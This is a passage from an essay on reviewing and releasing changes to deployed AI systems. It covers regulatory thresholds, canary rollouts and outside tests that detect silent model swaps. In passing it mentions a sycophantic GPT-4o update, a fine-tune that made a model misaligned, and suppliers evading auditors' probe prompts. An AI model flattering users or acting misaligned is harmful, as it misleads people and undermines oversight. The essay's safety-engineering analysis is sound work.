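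The US rule also requires a plant to record safe upper and lower limits for conditions such as temperature and pressure. An engineer who knows that a reactor is safe up to a given pressure can judge many changes without an experiment. AI developers have no such limits for most of what a model does, and test results on one set of questions may not hold for another.

Replacement in kind is hard to define for similar reasons. A pipe's design specification fits on a drawing, but two models can have the same architecture, training recipe and benchmark scores and still behave differently, as Yan and colleagues' two equally accurate image classifiers did. Retraining therefore should not count as replacement in kind, even with an unchanged recipe.

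Moving identical weights to an identical server probably should be exempt from review, but the exemption becomes risky when the old and new setups match less closely. Anthropic's engineers would very likely have classed their August 2025 load-balancing change as routine, as Nypro's managers did with the bypass pipe at Flixborough. One workable test is to send the same inputs to the old and new systems and compare the probabilities they assign to each token. This test could still miss some faults, since the compiler bug that Anthropic exposed that month appeared only at certain batch sizes.

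The number of changes is another difficulty. The rule requires affected workers to be trained before each restart, which suits a plant that modifies a unit occasionally, but a chatbot's operator may change something every day. AI systems now write many of these changes. Willison reports that, on the Claude Code team, an AI tool in Anthropic's Slack workspace now accounts for 65% of the code changes that product engineering accepts.

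Researchers have begun to apply older risk-management methods to the most capable AI systems. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) describes this work as still comparatively limited. It cites two 2025 proposals, by Campos and colleagues and by Wisakanto and colleagues, that adapt practices from nuclear power and aviation. The survey covers planning through mitigation. To keep its scope manageable, it leaves out monitoring, review and record-keeping, the stages where one would expect to find rules for changing a system already in use.

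For now, the closest thing to management of change may be what developers adopt after an incident. Anthropic has promised to test every change to Claude Code's prompt on each model and to improve its tools for auditing prompt changes. It has also promised a broader set of evaluations, a gradual rollout and a "soak period", a wait to see whether problems appear, for any change that might trade off against intelligence. The promise to test every prompt change seems stronger than the promise of these extra checks, because it doesn't require anyone to judge beforehand whether a change is risky. An engineer could honestly have said that the 25-word limit involved no trade-off, since weeks of testing had found no problems.

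### The evidence against approval boards

Many software engineers would object that this kind of review slows work down without making it safer. Large companies have long sent changes to a change advisory board, a group outside the team that wrote the change. DORA's *Streamlining change approval* reports that heavyweight approval hurts delivery performance and that researchers found no evidence linking formal external review to fewer failed changes. DORA is a programme that Nicole Forsgren, Jez Humble and Gene Kim began in 2015 to survey software teams about their practices and results.

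In their 2018 book *Accelerate*, the three researchers reported that teams needing external approval took longer to deliver changes, released less often and were slower to restore service after a failure. Their share of failed changes was no lower. In a passage quoted in Team Topologies' *When DORA metrics meet governance in banking*, the researchers called external approval "worse than having no change approval process at all". They recommended review by colleagues on the same team, with automated checks to catch bad changes.

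The finding on speed matters for safety because a slow process also delays fixes. If a board meets once a week and fixes are ready at random times, each waits three and a half days on average. Anthropic's cap on reply length lasted four days, so an average wait for a weekly board would have nearly doubled how long the harm lasted.

The finding on failures is weaker. These are correlations from surveys, and companies with fragile systems or a history of outages may be more likely to set up boards, which could hide a real benefit. The measure of failure also has problems. According to RedMonk (2025), the change failure rate consistently behaved like an outlier among DORA's measures. In 2024 DORA added a second measure of instability, the share of deployments that were unplanned and made only because of a problem in production. For both reasons, the missing correlation is not strong evidence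 that boards do nothing to prevent failures.

A general failure rate also could not show whether review prevents rare disasters. Suppose that 10% of changes fail and that one failure in a thousand is severe. A review board that prevented only the severe failures would lower the failure rate from 10% to 9.99%, a difference too small for a survey to detect. Chemical plants adopted management of change to prevent events like the Flixborough explosion, so the DORA findings are much stronger evidence against using boards for ordinary changes than against using them for dangerous ones.

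DORA's later work suggests that pressure on reviewers is growing. In *DORA 2025 State of AI-assisted Software Development Report*, DeBellis, Storer and colleagues (2025) concluded from nearly 5,000 survey responses that AI mainly amplifies what an organisation already does well or badly. TechTarget reported that the use of AI coding tools was no longer associated with slower delivery, but was still associated with less stable software. If AI tools increase the speed of changes more than their quality, it becomes harder to review each change by hand and riskier to skip review.

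### Matching the review to the risk

Process-safety engineers share some of this concern. Mundy warns that an inefficient procedure delays safety improvements and tempts people to bypass it. He recommends that the seniority of the approver match the risk that remains after precautions. He also describes databases that stop a change at each stage until a suitably qualified person signs. At an AI company, such software could have stopped the unauthorised edits to Grok's prompt, if no employee could bypass it. It would also meet the common regulatory requirement, which DORA mentions, that someone other than the author approve each change.

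Limiting full reviews to a few changes can save a lot of staff time. Suppose a company makes 100 changes a week, and a full review takes four people three hours. Reviewing every change fully would take 1,200 hours a week, the work of 30 full-time staff. If only five changes get a full review, and the other 95 get automated tests and 15 minutes of a colleague's time, the total falls to about 84 hours, the work of roughly two staff.

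Much then depends on choosing the right five. According to Willison, Anthropic's staff still review critical changes to Claude Code by hand but rely increasingly on automated review for the product's "outer layers". This division makes sense for ordinary code, but an outer layer can have a large effect on a model's behaviour. The size of a change is also a poor guide to its risk, since the 25-word limit was a single line of text. It would be better to sort changes by how many users and models they reach and how hard their effects would be to reverse.

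### Emergency changes

Waiting for a review is sometimes more dangerous than making the change at once. Few people would have wanted OpenAI's overnight edit to ChatGPT's prompt in April 2025 to wait for a committee. Plant operators face the same difficulty, since many plants run day and night without full engineering support on every shift. Mundy writes that some operators allow emergency changes through a shorter procedure and assess them fully at the first opportunity. The shorter procedure must keep the core of the normal one, and someone competent to judge the change must be available whenever the plant is running.

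For a system prompt, the core of the review might be a written description of the edit, a second person's agreement and a short set of safety tests. The second person matters most at night, when engineers may be tired. Bridges and Clark estimate that workers who have put in many extra hours before a plant restart can make errors 10 or 20 times as often as usual, and engineers who have spent a weekend on an incident presumably make more errors too.

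Companies also tend to forget emergency changes once the emergency is over. Mundy recommends giving every temporary change a due date and having managers track how many are overdue. The workaround that Anthropic's engineers added to Claude's sampling code in December 2024 stayed for eight months, and they removed it without knowing everything it did. With a due date, somebody would have reviewed it sooner, but might well have accepted the same mistaken explanation that the engineers believed in August.

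## Which changes require a new safety assessment

A company that gives only some of its changes a full safety assessment needs a rule for choosing them. Suppose it makes 100 changes a week and has four teams that can each complete one assessment every two weeks. The teams can assess 104 of the year's 5,200 changes. Requiring an assessment for every change would block almost all updates, including repairs. But if the teams assess only the 104 largest changes, and one in 500 of the others is harmful, about ten harmful changes a year will reach users without an assessment.

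Chemical plants exempt only replacements in kind from a new safety assessment, but a replacement in kind is hard to define for a neural network. Lawmakers and AI developers use other criteria. Some rules depend on whether the developer planned for the change, and others on how much computing power it used or what the system can do afterwards.

### The EU's "substantial modification"

Under the EU AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system, such as software that screens job applicants, must complete a conformity assessment before selling it. The provider is usually the company that developed the system, and the assessment checks the system against rules on matters such as accuracy, data and human oversight. Article 43(4) requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification". As adopted in 2024, Article 3(23) defines this as a change made after release that was "not foreseen or planned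 in the initial conformity assessment" and that either affects the system's compliance with those rules or modifies its intended purpose.

No provider has to follow this rule yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed it because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Under the amended *Article 113*, the high-risk rules apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in listed areas such as employment and education, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices.

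A provider often can't tell whether a change has affected compliance until it has tested the changed system, and that testing is much of the work the threshold is supposed to limit. The European Commission's *Recital 128*, an explanatory passage of the Act, more loosely covers any change that "may affect the compliance" of a system, and gives a new operating system as an example. A provider could apply this wording before testing anything, but would have to reassess the system far more often.

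CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) gives the example of a retailer that buys a system to rank applicants for entry-level jobs. If the retailer also uses the system to choose employees for promotion, feeds it attendance records and adds video analysis, the retailer has probably made a substantial modification. CERRE is a Brussels think tank, and its members Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft supported or contributed to the paper's series.

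Smaller changes to the same system are harder to classify. The retailer might retrain the model on the latest twelve months of applications, which could slightly change how accurate it is for different demographic groups. Staff might lower the cut-off for the shortlist in the vendor's settings menu, or the vendor might replace the underlying language model with a newer one. The classification depends largely on what the first assessment covered. CERRE points out that this gives providers a strategic choice, because a broader initial assessment lets them treat more later changes as planned.

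When a modified product needs a new assessment, EU product guidance lets the manufacturer skip tests on aspects that the modification did not affect. This may save little testing for a neural network, because a developer can seldom be sure which behaviours fine-tuning left unchanged.

In June 2026, the Commission was still preparing guidelines on substantial modification. CERRE recommends that the guidelines cover changes to the model, its tools, prompts and filters, and the people responsible for overseeing it. Including changes in those people would go further than the US chemical rule.

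A system can also need its first assessment without any technical change. If a company builds a tool that filters CVs on top of a general-purpose chatbot, the company becomes the provider of a high-risk system, even though the model has not changed. It is less clear whether the same applies if HR staff just use the chatbot to summarise CVs.

### Plans approved in advance

Under Article 43(4), a change to a system that keeps learning after release is not a substantial modification if the provider determined it in advance and the initial assessment covered it. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, has a more detailed version of this idea, called a predetermined change control plan. A manufacturer submits the plan with the device. Once the FDA has authorised both, the manufacturer can make the planned changes without applying again.

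The plan has three parts. Take a hypothetical program that looks for collapsed lungs on chest X-rays.

1. *Description of modifications.* The manufacturer lists the specific changes it intends to make, such as retraining on images from two more brands of scanner. The changes must stay within the program's intended use, so this plan could not add a search for tumours.
2. *Modification protocol.* For each change, the manufacturer sets out how it will collect data, retrain the model, test it and release it. The protocol includes a pass mark, for example that the new version must find at least 92% of the collapsed lungs in a set of unseen images.
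3. *Impact assessment.* The manufacturer compares the program with and without each change, weighs the benefits against the risks, and explains how the protocol controls those risks. It also considers how the changes might affect one another.

When the new images arrive, the manufacturer retrains the model and runs the agreed tests. If the new version detects only 91% of the collapsed lungs, the manufacturer can't release it under the plan. A change not described in the plan may need a new application.

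In February 2020 the FDA authorised Caption Guidance, an early device with such a plan. The software helps medical staff capture ultrasound images of the heart. Congress wrote these plans into law in December 2022.

One objection is that nobody can know in advance what retraining will do. Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025) knew of no technique for calculating the most that a given amount of fine-tuning could change a model's behaviour, and they doubted that anyone would develop one soon. Their study, *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models*, was written for the European Commission's research centre.

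The FDA's approach partly avoids this problem because the manufacturer commits to a test and a pass mark and does not have to predict the result. The protection then depends on the test. Suppose a new version of the X-ray program has a true detection rate of 90% for collapsed lungs, and the test set contains 200 of them. The program would reach the 92% pass mark by luck about one time in five, and a manufacturer that kept retraining until a version passed would have several chances for this to happen.

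A pre-approved update plan for one AI system can also miss effects on others. CERRE describes a hospital where one AI system estimates each patient's risk before surgery, and another uses that estimate to set how readily it raises an alarm on the ward. The maker of the first system updates it under such a plan, making it more accurate for elderly patients. Suppose the alarm system monitors patients closely if their estimated risk is above 10%, and the update lowers the estimate for many elderly patients from 12% to 9%. The alarm system now treats these patients as low-risk, although its maker tested the less sensitive alarm settings on a low-risk group that did not include them. Their alarms might come too late, even though the alarm system itself has not changed.

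### The compute test for modified models

The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models. A company that fine-tunes someone else's model takes on a provider's duties only if the fine-tuning significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk (the risk of very large-scale harm). According to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 27*, the European Commission assumes such a change if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. If the company can't find out or estimate the original figure, the threshold is a third of $10^{25}$ operations for a model with systemic risk and a third of $10^{23}$ for other models. The Commission expects modifiers to become providers only in "exceptional circumstances", according to its *General FAQ*.

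In ordinary fine-tuning, each token takes about as much computation as it did in the original training, so the test mostly compares how much text each used. If the developer trained the original model on 15 trillion tokens, a modifier would have to fine-tune it on more than 5 trillion to reach the threshold. Fine-tuning on 10 million tokens falls short by a factor of 500,000. The fine-tuning on risky financial data that made Llama-3.3-70B misaligned almost certainly fell far below the threshold too.

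The Commission designed the test to decide who carries a provider's legal duties, not whether a change is safe. A clinic that adjusts a rented model could hardly document how the supplier trained it. Even a modifier whose change exceeds the threshold has duties only for that change, according to Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025).

The test also does not apply to the original developer. Orrick explains that anything the developer does to a model after the large pre-training run is part of the same model's lifecycle. OpenAI's GPT-4o update of April 2025 would therefore not have created a new model under these guidelines, however much computing power it used.

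### The Code of Practice

The original developer still has to assess systemic risk throughout the model's life. A voluntary Code of Practice describes how it can do so. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) drafts the promises that a developer might make under the Code. METR is a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models. In its draft, the developer repeats the full risk assessment whenever there are "material changes" to any of several things:

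- the model's capabilities
- its propensities, meaning how it tends to behave
- its configurations
- its affordances, such as the tools and access it has
- the developer's earlier judgment that the risk was acceptable, or the assumptions behind that judgment

The developer also repeats the assessment every six months for its most capable models. It can skip this if the model's capabilities, propensities and affordances have not changed since its last report to the EU's AI Office, if it will release a more capable model within a month, or if the model counts as "similarly safe or safer".

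Because the list includes propensities and configurations, it can cover changes that use hardly any computing power, such as a new personality or an edited prompt. But someone has to recognise the change as material. OpenAI expected the GPT-4o update to be subtle, so it would probably have judged a reassessment unnecessary. Under METR's draft, developers always assess four systemic risks: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control and harmful manipulation. It is debatable whether flattery counts as harmful manipulation.

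The six-month cycle is a slow way to catch faults that other checks miss. If a fault appears at a random time, the next assessment would be three months away on average. OpenAI changed its ChatGPT pointer about every five weeks in 2026, so about five changes would fall between assessments.

METR also suggests lighter, partly automated tests during development, such as at every doubling of effective compute (computing power adjusted for better training methods), at the end of each post-training phase, and just before the model gets new tools. Its draft leaves a space for developers to justify the points they choose.

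The deadline for the assessment is also unclear, because many developers first test an update on some of their users. The AI Act exempts research and testing before release, but not "testing in real-world conditions". For high-risk systems, Article 60 sets out how to run such tests. CERRE finds no equivalent for general-purpose models, so an A/B test like the one OpenAI ran on the GPT-4o update might count as either research or a release.

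### Company frameworks and state laws

The largest developers also have their own safety policies. Of the 12 policies in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), all but those of Cohere, Nvidia and xAI set out when or how often the company will evaluate its models.

Most of the policies use capability thresholds, such as the ability to help a novice make a biological weapon. OpenAI's framework tracks biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. An update that made a model sycophantic would reach none of its thresholds. Google DeepMind also tracks harmful manipulation and misalignment, which are closer to sycophancy.

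OpenAI and Google DeepMind have different triggers for a new assessment. Version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, from April 2025, covers a new or updated deployment if it could plausibly reach a capability threshold that the existing safeguards do not address. Axios reported in August 2026 that OpenAI planned to rewrite its safety rules, so this rule may change. Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, from September 2025, requires a full assessment when the company first releases a new model externally. Later versions of the model need another only if they have meaningful new capabilities or perform materially better.

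Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy required a full assessment after a fourfold increase in effective compute, or once six months' worth of fine-tuning and similar improvements had built up. Under the second condition, a series of small changes would eventually require an assessment. Version 3.0 replaced this policy in February 2026 and relies on periodic Risk Reports.

California's Senate Bill 53 requires a developer to publish a transparency report when it releases a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. The law lets large developers decide how much change is enough, but they must explain in their published frameworks how they decide. They know their models best, but they can choose a threshold that few of their updates would reach. The amended version of New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, follows California's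 law closely and will probably leave developers similar freedom.

### Three changes compared

The table applies these tests to a fine-tune that uses little computing power, a one-line edit to a system prompt, and a rollback to a version the developer assessed earlier. No single system would face every test, because the FDA regulates medical devices and the compute test covers only companies that modify someone else's model.

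| Test | Small fine-tune | One-line prompt edit | Rollback to an assessed version |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU substantial modification | Caught if unplanned and it affects compliance or purpose | Caught on the same conditions | Probably escapes |
| FDA change control plan | Escapes a new application if the plan covers it and it passes the tests | Escapes on the same conditions | Probably escapes |
| Commission's compute test | Escapes | Escapes | Escapes |
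| Code of Practice | Caught if behaviour changes materially | Caught if the new configuration is a material change | Probably escapes, unless tools or access have changed |
| OpenAI and Google DeepMind frameworks | Escapes unless capabilities rise enough | Almost always escapes | Escapes |
| Anthropic's version 3.0 | Probably waits for the next Risk Report | Probably waits for the next Risk Report | Probably waits for the next Risk Report |
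| California's law | Depends on the developer's own threshold | Probably escapes | Probably escapes |

Prompt edits are the changes most likely to be mistakenly left without a new safety assessment. Anthropic's 25-word limit, for example, used no training compute and added no capability. The tests that could in principle flag such an edit require the developer to already know its effect.

A rollback may need a new safety assessment, although it has the strongest case for an exemption because somebody has already assessed that version. The earlier assessment covered the old model with the prompt, tools and filters in use at the time. If the operator has since given the system access to email, nobody has assessed the old model with that access.

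### Thresholds based on size or on behaviour

Size is convenient to measure because a developer knows before a training run starts how much computing power it will use and can schedule an assessment, and a regulator can later check the figure against the company's records. Size is also a reasonable guide to large gains in capability, the main concern of the company frameworks, but it is a poor guide to changes in behavior, as the GPT-4o update and the narrow fine-tuning experiments show.

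Pacchiardi and colleagues propose measuring changes in behaviour directly. A developer could compare the two versions' scores across a range of abilities, or compare their answers question by question. The second method would also reveal negative flips, which are questions that only the old version answered correctly, even when the average score improved. The researchers treat computing power and the amount of training data as easier substitutes, but say experiments would first need to show how well these predict changes in behaviour. They leave policymakers to set the threshold for a new assessment.

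They also argue that some changes, such as a move to different hardware, might not alter behaviour and so would not create a new model. That is true in principle, but two of Anthropic's faults in August 2025 came from what looked like technical changes to its serving software. A developer has to test a model's behaviour to know whether a change has altered it.

Behavioural tests also produce false alarms. Suppose a developer measures 20 independent behaviours and orders a full assessment if any of them changes significantly at the usual 5% level. A harmless change would trigger an assessment 64% of the time ($1 - 0.95^{20}$). A stricter level of 0.25% for each behaviour would reduce this to about 5%, but the tests would miss more real harm. A test with an 80% chance of detecting a given drop at the 5% level would have about a 41% chance at the stricter level.

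Using both kinds of threshold therefore seems best. Every change, including a prompt edit, would get a short behavioural test, and a bad result would lead to a full assessment. A large training run, a new tool or a new purpose would require a full assessment regardless of the scores, because a short test might not cover the system's new abilities.

The developer should compare each version with the last one it fully assessed, because small losses can build up if it compares each version only with the previous one. Suppose a fully assessed model refuses 99% of harmful requests, the developer tolerates a drop of one percentage point, and each of ten updates lowers the rate by half a point. Every update passes when compared with the version before it, yet the final model refuses only 94%. Compared with the fully assessed model, the third update would have failed, with a total drop of 1.5 points.

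## Detecting a bad change during release

Some bad changes pass every pre-release test because the test system differs from the live one and users do things that no tester thought of. If the developer releases such a change to everyone at once, the fault affects everyone. A staged rollout first gives the change to a small canary group, which engineers compare with a control group still using the old version. Google's *Canarying Releases* describes the method as effectively an A/B test.

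Skipping the canary release can be risky even when a change looks safe. YouTube's engineers pushed a new caching configuration to the whole service because they were fairly sure it would do no harm, and it crippled the site for 13 minutes, according to Walcer and colleagues. Waze, which makes a navigation app, estimates that canary releases can prevent a quarter of its incidents, according to Davidovich and Chamley in *Canary analysis*. That estimate may not apply to AI, because a broken navigation server usually returns an error or responds slowly, while a chatbot can give dangerous advice promptly and without returning an error.

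### The rollout as an algorithm

Before the release, the team sets the size of the canary, the length of the soak period, the minimum number of cases, the measures to compare and the limits that will stop the release. If the team left these choices until the results came in, people who wanted to ship could find reasons to dismiss a bad result.

1. Give the new version to a small share of users, say 1%. At the same time, start a control group of equal size on the old version.
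2. Watch the critical measures continuously, such as crashes and failed requests. If one crosses its limit, halt and roll back automatically.
3. If the canary has not yet handled the minimum number of cases, or the soak period has not ended, keep waiting.
4. Compare the two groups on every chosen measure. If the canary is clearly worse, halt and roll back. If data are missing or contradictory, hold the release at its current size and ask a person to decide.
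5. If the canary is no worse, widen it, for example to 5%, then 25%, then everyone, and return to step 2 each time.

Google warns against the simplest control, which is the same service before the change. A team that releases on a Monday, for example, would be comparing a working day with a weekend, when people use the service differently. Spinnaker's *Best practices for configuring canary*, a guide to an open-source release tool, recommends using a fresh copy of the old version as the control instead of the existing production servers. The copy starts at the same time as the canary and receives the same amount and type of traffic, so the version and its configuration are the main difference between the groups.

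The canary and control groups can still affect each other. In one of Google's examples, the canary's answer to a client's first request changes the second request, which goes to the control. This problem is especially severe for chatbots, because each new message includes the earlier answers. A developer should therefore assign each user, rather than each request, to a version. The developer also needs some absolute limits, since a canary that overloads a shared database could slow both groups equally, and comparing them would not reveal the problem.

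AWS's *OPS06-BP04 Automate testing and rollback* recommends that software start a rollback automatically when a preset condition is met. *Canary Analysis Service* (Davidovič and Beyer, 2018) describes a Google system that automatically evaluates hundreds of thousands of changes a day. It returns a pass or a fail, or no verdict if the monitoring data are unavailable. It gives no confidence score, so that the rollout tool doesn't have to interpret one.

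That system needs at least five minutes of data, which may be enough for a crash rate but is far too short for most changes in a model's behaviour. It also learns what is normal for each service, so if an engineer keeps retrying a release that failed for a good reason, it eventually classifies the dangerous behaviour as normal and stops flagging it. An AI company that copied this design would be wise to require a human decision after the second failure.

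Teams can easily cut soak periods short when several changes are waiting. AWS's *REL08-BP05 Deploy changes with automation* lists releasing changes in quick succession without "bake time" among common bad practices. Google suggests using the clearest signals, such as crashes, while the canary is small, and leaving subtler measures for later stages with more traffic.

### How many cases a comparison needs

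Suppose a canary handles 3,000 conversations and none causes serious harm. If the true rate of serious harm is $p$, the chance of seeing none in $n$ independent conversations is $(1-p)^n$. This chance falls to 5% when $p$ is about $3/n$, so the 95% upper bound on the rate is about 0.1%. A service with a million conversations a day could pass this test and still cause serious harm in up to 1,000 of them.

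Comparing two versions takes more data. To tell a harm rate of 2 in 1,000 from 1 in 1,000, at the usual 5% significance level and with an 80% chance of success, a developer needs about

$$n = \frac{7.85\,(0.002 \times 0.998 + 0.001 \times 0.999)}{0.001^2} \approx 23{,}500$$

cases in each group. A 1% canary on the same service would take more than two days to collect them. By then the new version would have harmed about 47 people, compared with about 23 in the control group. That may be an acceptable price for discovering that a model has become ruder. For dangerous medical advice it is not, and the team should investigate the first confirmed case instead of waiting for a significant difference.

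The formula also assumes that the developer can recognise every harm. In practice, an automated monitor would have to flag most of them. Suppose the monitor catches 80% of harmful answers and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. When the harm rate doubles, the flagged rate rises only from 1.08% to 1.16%, because most flags are false alarms. The test then needs about 280,000 cases per group, 12 times as many as the formula gives.

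Each extra measure monitored during a release adds false alarms, and engineers who see many false alarms will start to ignore them. Google recommends a dozen measures at most, and in its automated system one failed check fails the whole release. Extra measures also add false alarms when behavioural tests decide whether a change needs a full safety assessment.

A developer can collect some data on a new version without exposing users to it. In what Google calls traffic teeing, the service copies each request to the new version and discards the answer, so the user sees only the old version's reply. This works well for single questions but less well for conversations, because the user's next message responds to an answer the new version never gave. If the system is an agent, both versions could also act on the same request, such as by sending an email twice or trying to delete the same file.

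### A fault hidden in the average

Metrics for the whole service can dilute a canary's errors. In Google's example, a new version fails on 20% of requests and the canary gets 5% of traffic, so the overall error rate rises by only one percentage point, which may look like ordinary variation. Measuring the canary separately shows the 20% failure rate immediately.

A fault can also affect so few of the canary's requests that the overall failure rate barely changes. Anthropic's routing error of August 2025 sent 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests to the wrong servers. Anthropic has not published how often those requests failed, so the failure rates here are invented. Suppose the wrong servers raise the share of unsatisfactory answers from 5% to 15%. The overall share then rises by $0.008 \times 10 = 0.08$ percentage points, from 5% to 5.08%.

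| Comparison | Failure rates (invented) | Requests needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| All traffic, 0.8% misrouted | 5% and 5.08% | About 1.2 million |
| All traffic, 16% misrouted (the worst hour) | 5% and 6.6% | About 3,300 |
| Wrong servers against normal servers | 5% and 15% | About 140 |

The same fault is obvious when server pools are compared, though it barely shows in the average. If 0.8% of traffic goes to the wrong servers, about 17,500 requests, or 1.5% of 1.2 million, would have to pass through the service before 140 were misrouted.

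Engineers would not know in advance which pool to suspect, but they could check them all. With 50 pools, testing each at the 0.1% level would keep the chance of any false alarm at about 5%, and would raise the number of requests needed per comparison only from about 140 to 300.

It is harder to record which servers, chip type and software version produced each answer. Engineers use the word "observability" for how well they can infer a system's state and behaviour from such records. Comparisons between server pools also have to be fair. Servers meant for very long documents may get harder questions, which would make them look worse even when they work properly. Sending identical test questions to every pool avoids this. Anthropic has said it will run quality evaluations continuously on its live systems, partly to catch faults like this one.

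### What a comparison can miss

Collecting more data does not help detect a fault that improves the score being measured. Flattery improves user ratings, so an A/B test of the GPT-4o update ten times as large would only have made OpenAI more confident in the wrong answer. Developers should therefore include at least one measure that they did not train the model to improve, such as a sycophancy score on a sample of real answers.

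Evaluations can also miss faults that users notice. Anthropic's tests in 2025 did not detect the problems, in part because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. A model that makes an error and spends ten minutes fixing it still gets full marks on a test that checks only whether the final program works, but the user notices the delay. Anthropic has since built evaluations that distinguish working from broken systems more reliably, though it has not published by how much.

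Privacy rules limit what engineers can learn once they suspect a problem. At Anthropic, internal controls restrict when engineers can open a conversation, particularly if the user has not reported it as feedback. In 2025, these controls kept engineers from seeing the examples they needed to reproduce the faults. The rules protect users, so a company cannot realistically suspend them for every release.

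Software can detect some bad changes by counting anomalies, such as Thai characters in answers to English questions, without showing anyone the conversation. Anthropic has added a test for unexpected characters to its deployment process. Such tests can detect rare faults because these characters almost never appear in normal answers. If a fault corrupts one answer in 10,000, checking 30,000 answers gives a 95% chance of catching at least one corrupted answer. However, these tests detect only the kinds of fault that somebody has anticipated.

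Frequent releases make it harder to give each change its own test. Google strongly advises running one canary at a time, because overlapping canaries contaminate each other's results and are hard to keep track of. If each canary lasts three days, a team that follows this advice can make only about 120 changes a year. A team can instead assign users to each change independently and at random. The other changes are then spread about equally between users who have the change being tested and users who don't, so their effects mostly cancel out when the two groups are compared.

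Random assignment is less useful for detecting changes that cause harm only in combination, as Anthropic's cap on reply length did with other prompt edits. If two changes each reach a random 10% of users, only 1% of users get both.

Some harms take longer to appear than a canary lasts. The Claude Code bug of March 2026 affected only sessions that had been idle for more than an hour, so a canary shorter than that could not have revealed it. For systems that process long jobs, Google says the canary should last at least as long as one job. For a chatbot, the equivalent of a job might be a user's months-long habit of confiding in it. If the time to develop emotional dependence were exponentially distributed with a mean of 30 days, about 21% of the eventual cases would appear during a seven-day canary ($1 - e^{-7/30}$). A developer could keep a small group of users on the old version for several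 months after the release, which would preserve a control group that otherwise disappears when the rollout reaches everyone.

### What outsiders can see

Operators that rent a model have much less information. They can pin their requests to a dated snapshot, read the supplier's change log and rerun their own test questions. But a change log lists only what the supplier chooses to announce, and *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) points out that users have had no practical way to verify that a pinned version stays the same.

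Early attempts to detect model changes from outside were expensive or compared versions already known to be different. In 2023 Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou compared versions of ChatGPT on several benchmarks to study how its behaviour was changing over time. Chauvin and colleagues object that this approach takes thousands of queries and that the versions were explicitly different. The study could therefore show that releases differed, but not that a supposedly fixed model had changed. In 2025 the DailyBench project tested five models four times a day, but it stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day.

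Chauvin and colleagues found a much cheaper signal. Some suppliers return the log probabilities of the likeliest tokens along with the answer. The researchers send the single letter "x", request one token, and record these numbers. The numbers vary slightly between identical requests, partly because the chip processes other people's requests in the same batch. The test therefore has four steps:

1. Collect several responses from each of two periods.
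2. Average each token's log probability within each period, and measure how far apart the averages are.
3. Shuffle the responses between the periods many times, and measure the distance again after each shuffle.
4. If very few shuffles produce a distance as large as the real one, conclude that the system has changed.

In an experiment with 290 altered versions of five small open models, the test scored a comparison with an altered model higher than one with an unaltered model about 92% of the time. It could detect a single step of fine-tuning. A year of hourly checks would cost $0.14 at GPT-4.1 prices, compared with $332 for a slightly less accurate test based on benchmark questions.

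The researchers then watched 189 endpoints (addresses where a supplier offers a particular model) at 10 suppliers for more than four months. Hourly checks over a combined 42.8 years of observation amount to about 375,000 comparisons, so a 5% significance level would have produced nearly 19,000 false alarms. To avoid this, they set a far stricter limit of 12 standard deviations above each endpoint's recent average. They still found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open-weight models, which anyone can download and host.

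OpenAI's endpoints showed no changes in 6.9 combined years of observation. By the $3/n$ rule, their true rate could still be as high as 0.43 changes per endpoint per year, half the average of 0.86 across all suppliers.

A suspected change is not necessarily an incident, because the method cannot distinguish a new model from a new chip, or a repair from a fault. One of the 37 suspected changes was probably a superficial change in how the supplier displayed tokens. When the researchers asked suppliers about earlier suspected changes, Lambda and Nebius declined to give details, and xAI and Fireworks did not reply. Only 23% of the reachable endpoints on OpenRouter, a marketplace for models, returned log probabilities.

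*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to detect model changes using only the text of the answers. The method searches for prompts on which two tokens are almost tied as the model's most likely output. Tiny variations in the arithmetic make the model alternate between them, even at temperature zero. Even a small change to the model tends to break the tie, so that the model outputs the same token every time.

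Each check sends five such prompts three times each. If the model hasn't changed and two tokens are equally likely, a prompt will return the same token all three times in 25% of checks, so one prompt is weak evidence of a change. All five prompts would do this in only about one in 1,000 checks. The researchers found at least one usable prompt on 78% of the 131 endpoints they searched.

Researchers monitored 53 endpoints from an earlier set for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. Together AI's public change log confirms one of them. On 29 January 2026, the company redirected requests for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to a different 14-billion-parameter model. Operators could have learned of the change from the log, but not from the name of the model they requested.

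A dishonest supplier could recognise a prompt containing only "x" and answer it with the old model. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) therefore calls for prompts that look like ordinary traffic. Its test compares the answers with those of a reference copy that the auditor controls. The paper also covers suppliers that substitute another model on only some requests.

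Partial substitution is hard to detect because honest suppliers also use different settings. *API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) scores how surprising each answer would be if the advertised model had written it. It adjusts for shifts that affect all the answers, which different settings tend to cause, and counts the individual answers that are still unusually surprising. With 200 requests, the test wrongly flagged each of 26 honest endpoints at most 6.9% of the time.

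When a supplier swapped 10% of answers, Mei and colleagues' test caught it between 33% and 100% of the time in the four main comparisons. Doubling the number of requests raised the lowest figure to 62%. The test almost always missed one substitute, an earlier release of the same model, when the answers were long. Two older methods, including the rank-based test, detected no swaps in the main comparisons on short answers. Mei and colleagues work for a company and adapted the rival methods themselves, so other versions of those methods might do better. Their test needs the model's weights, which rules out Claude and GPT models.

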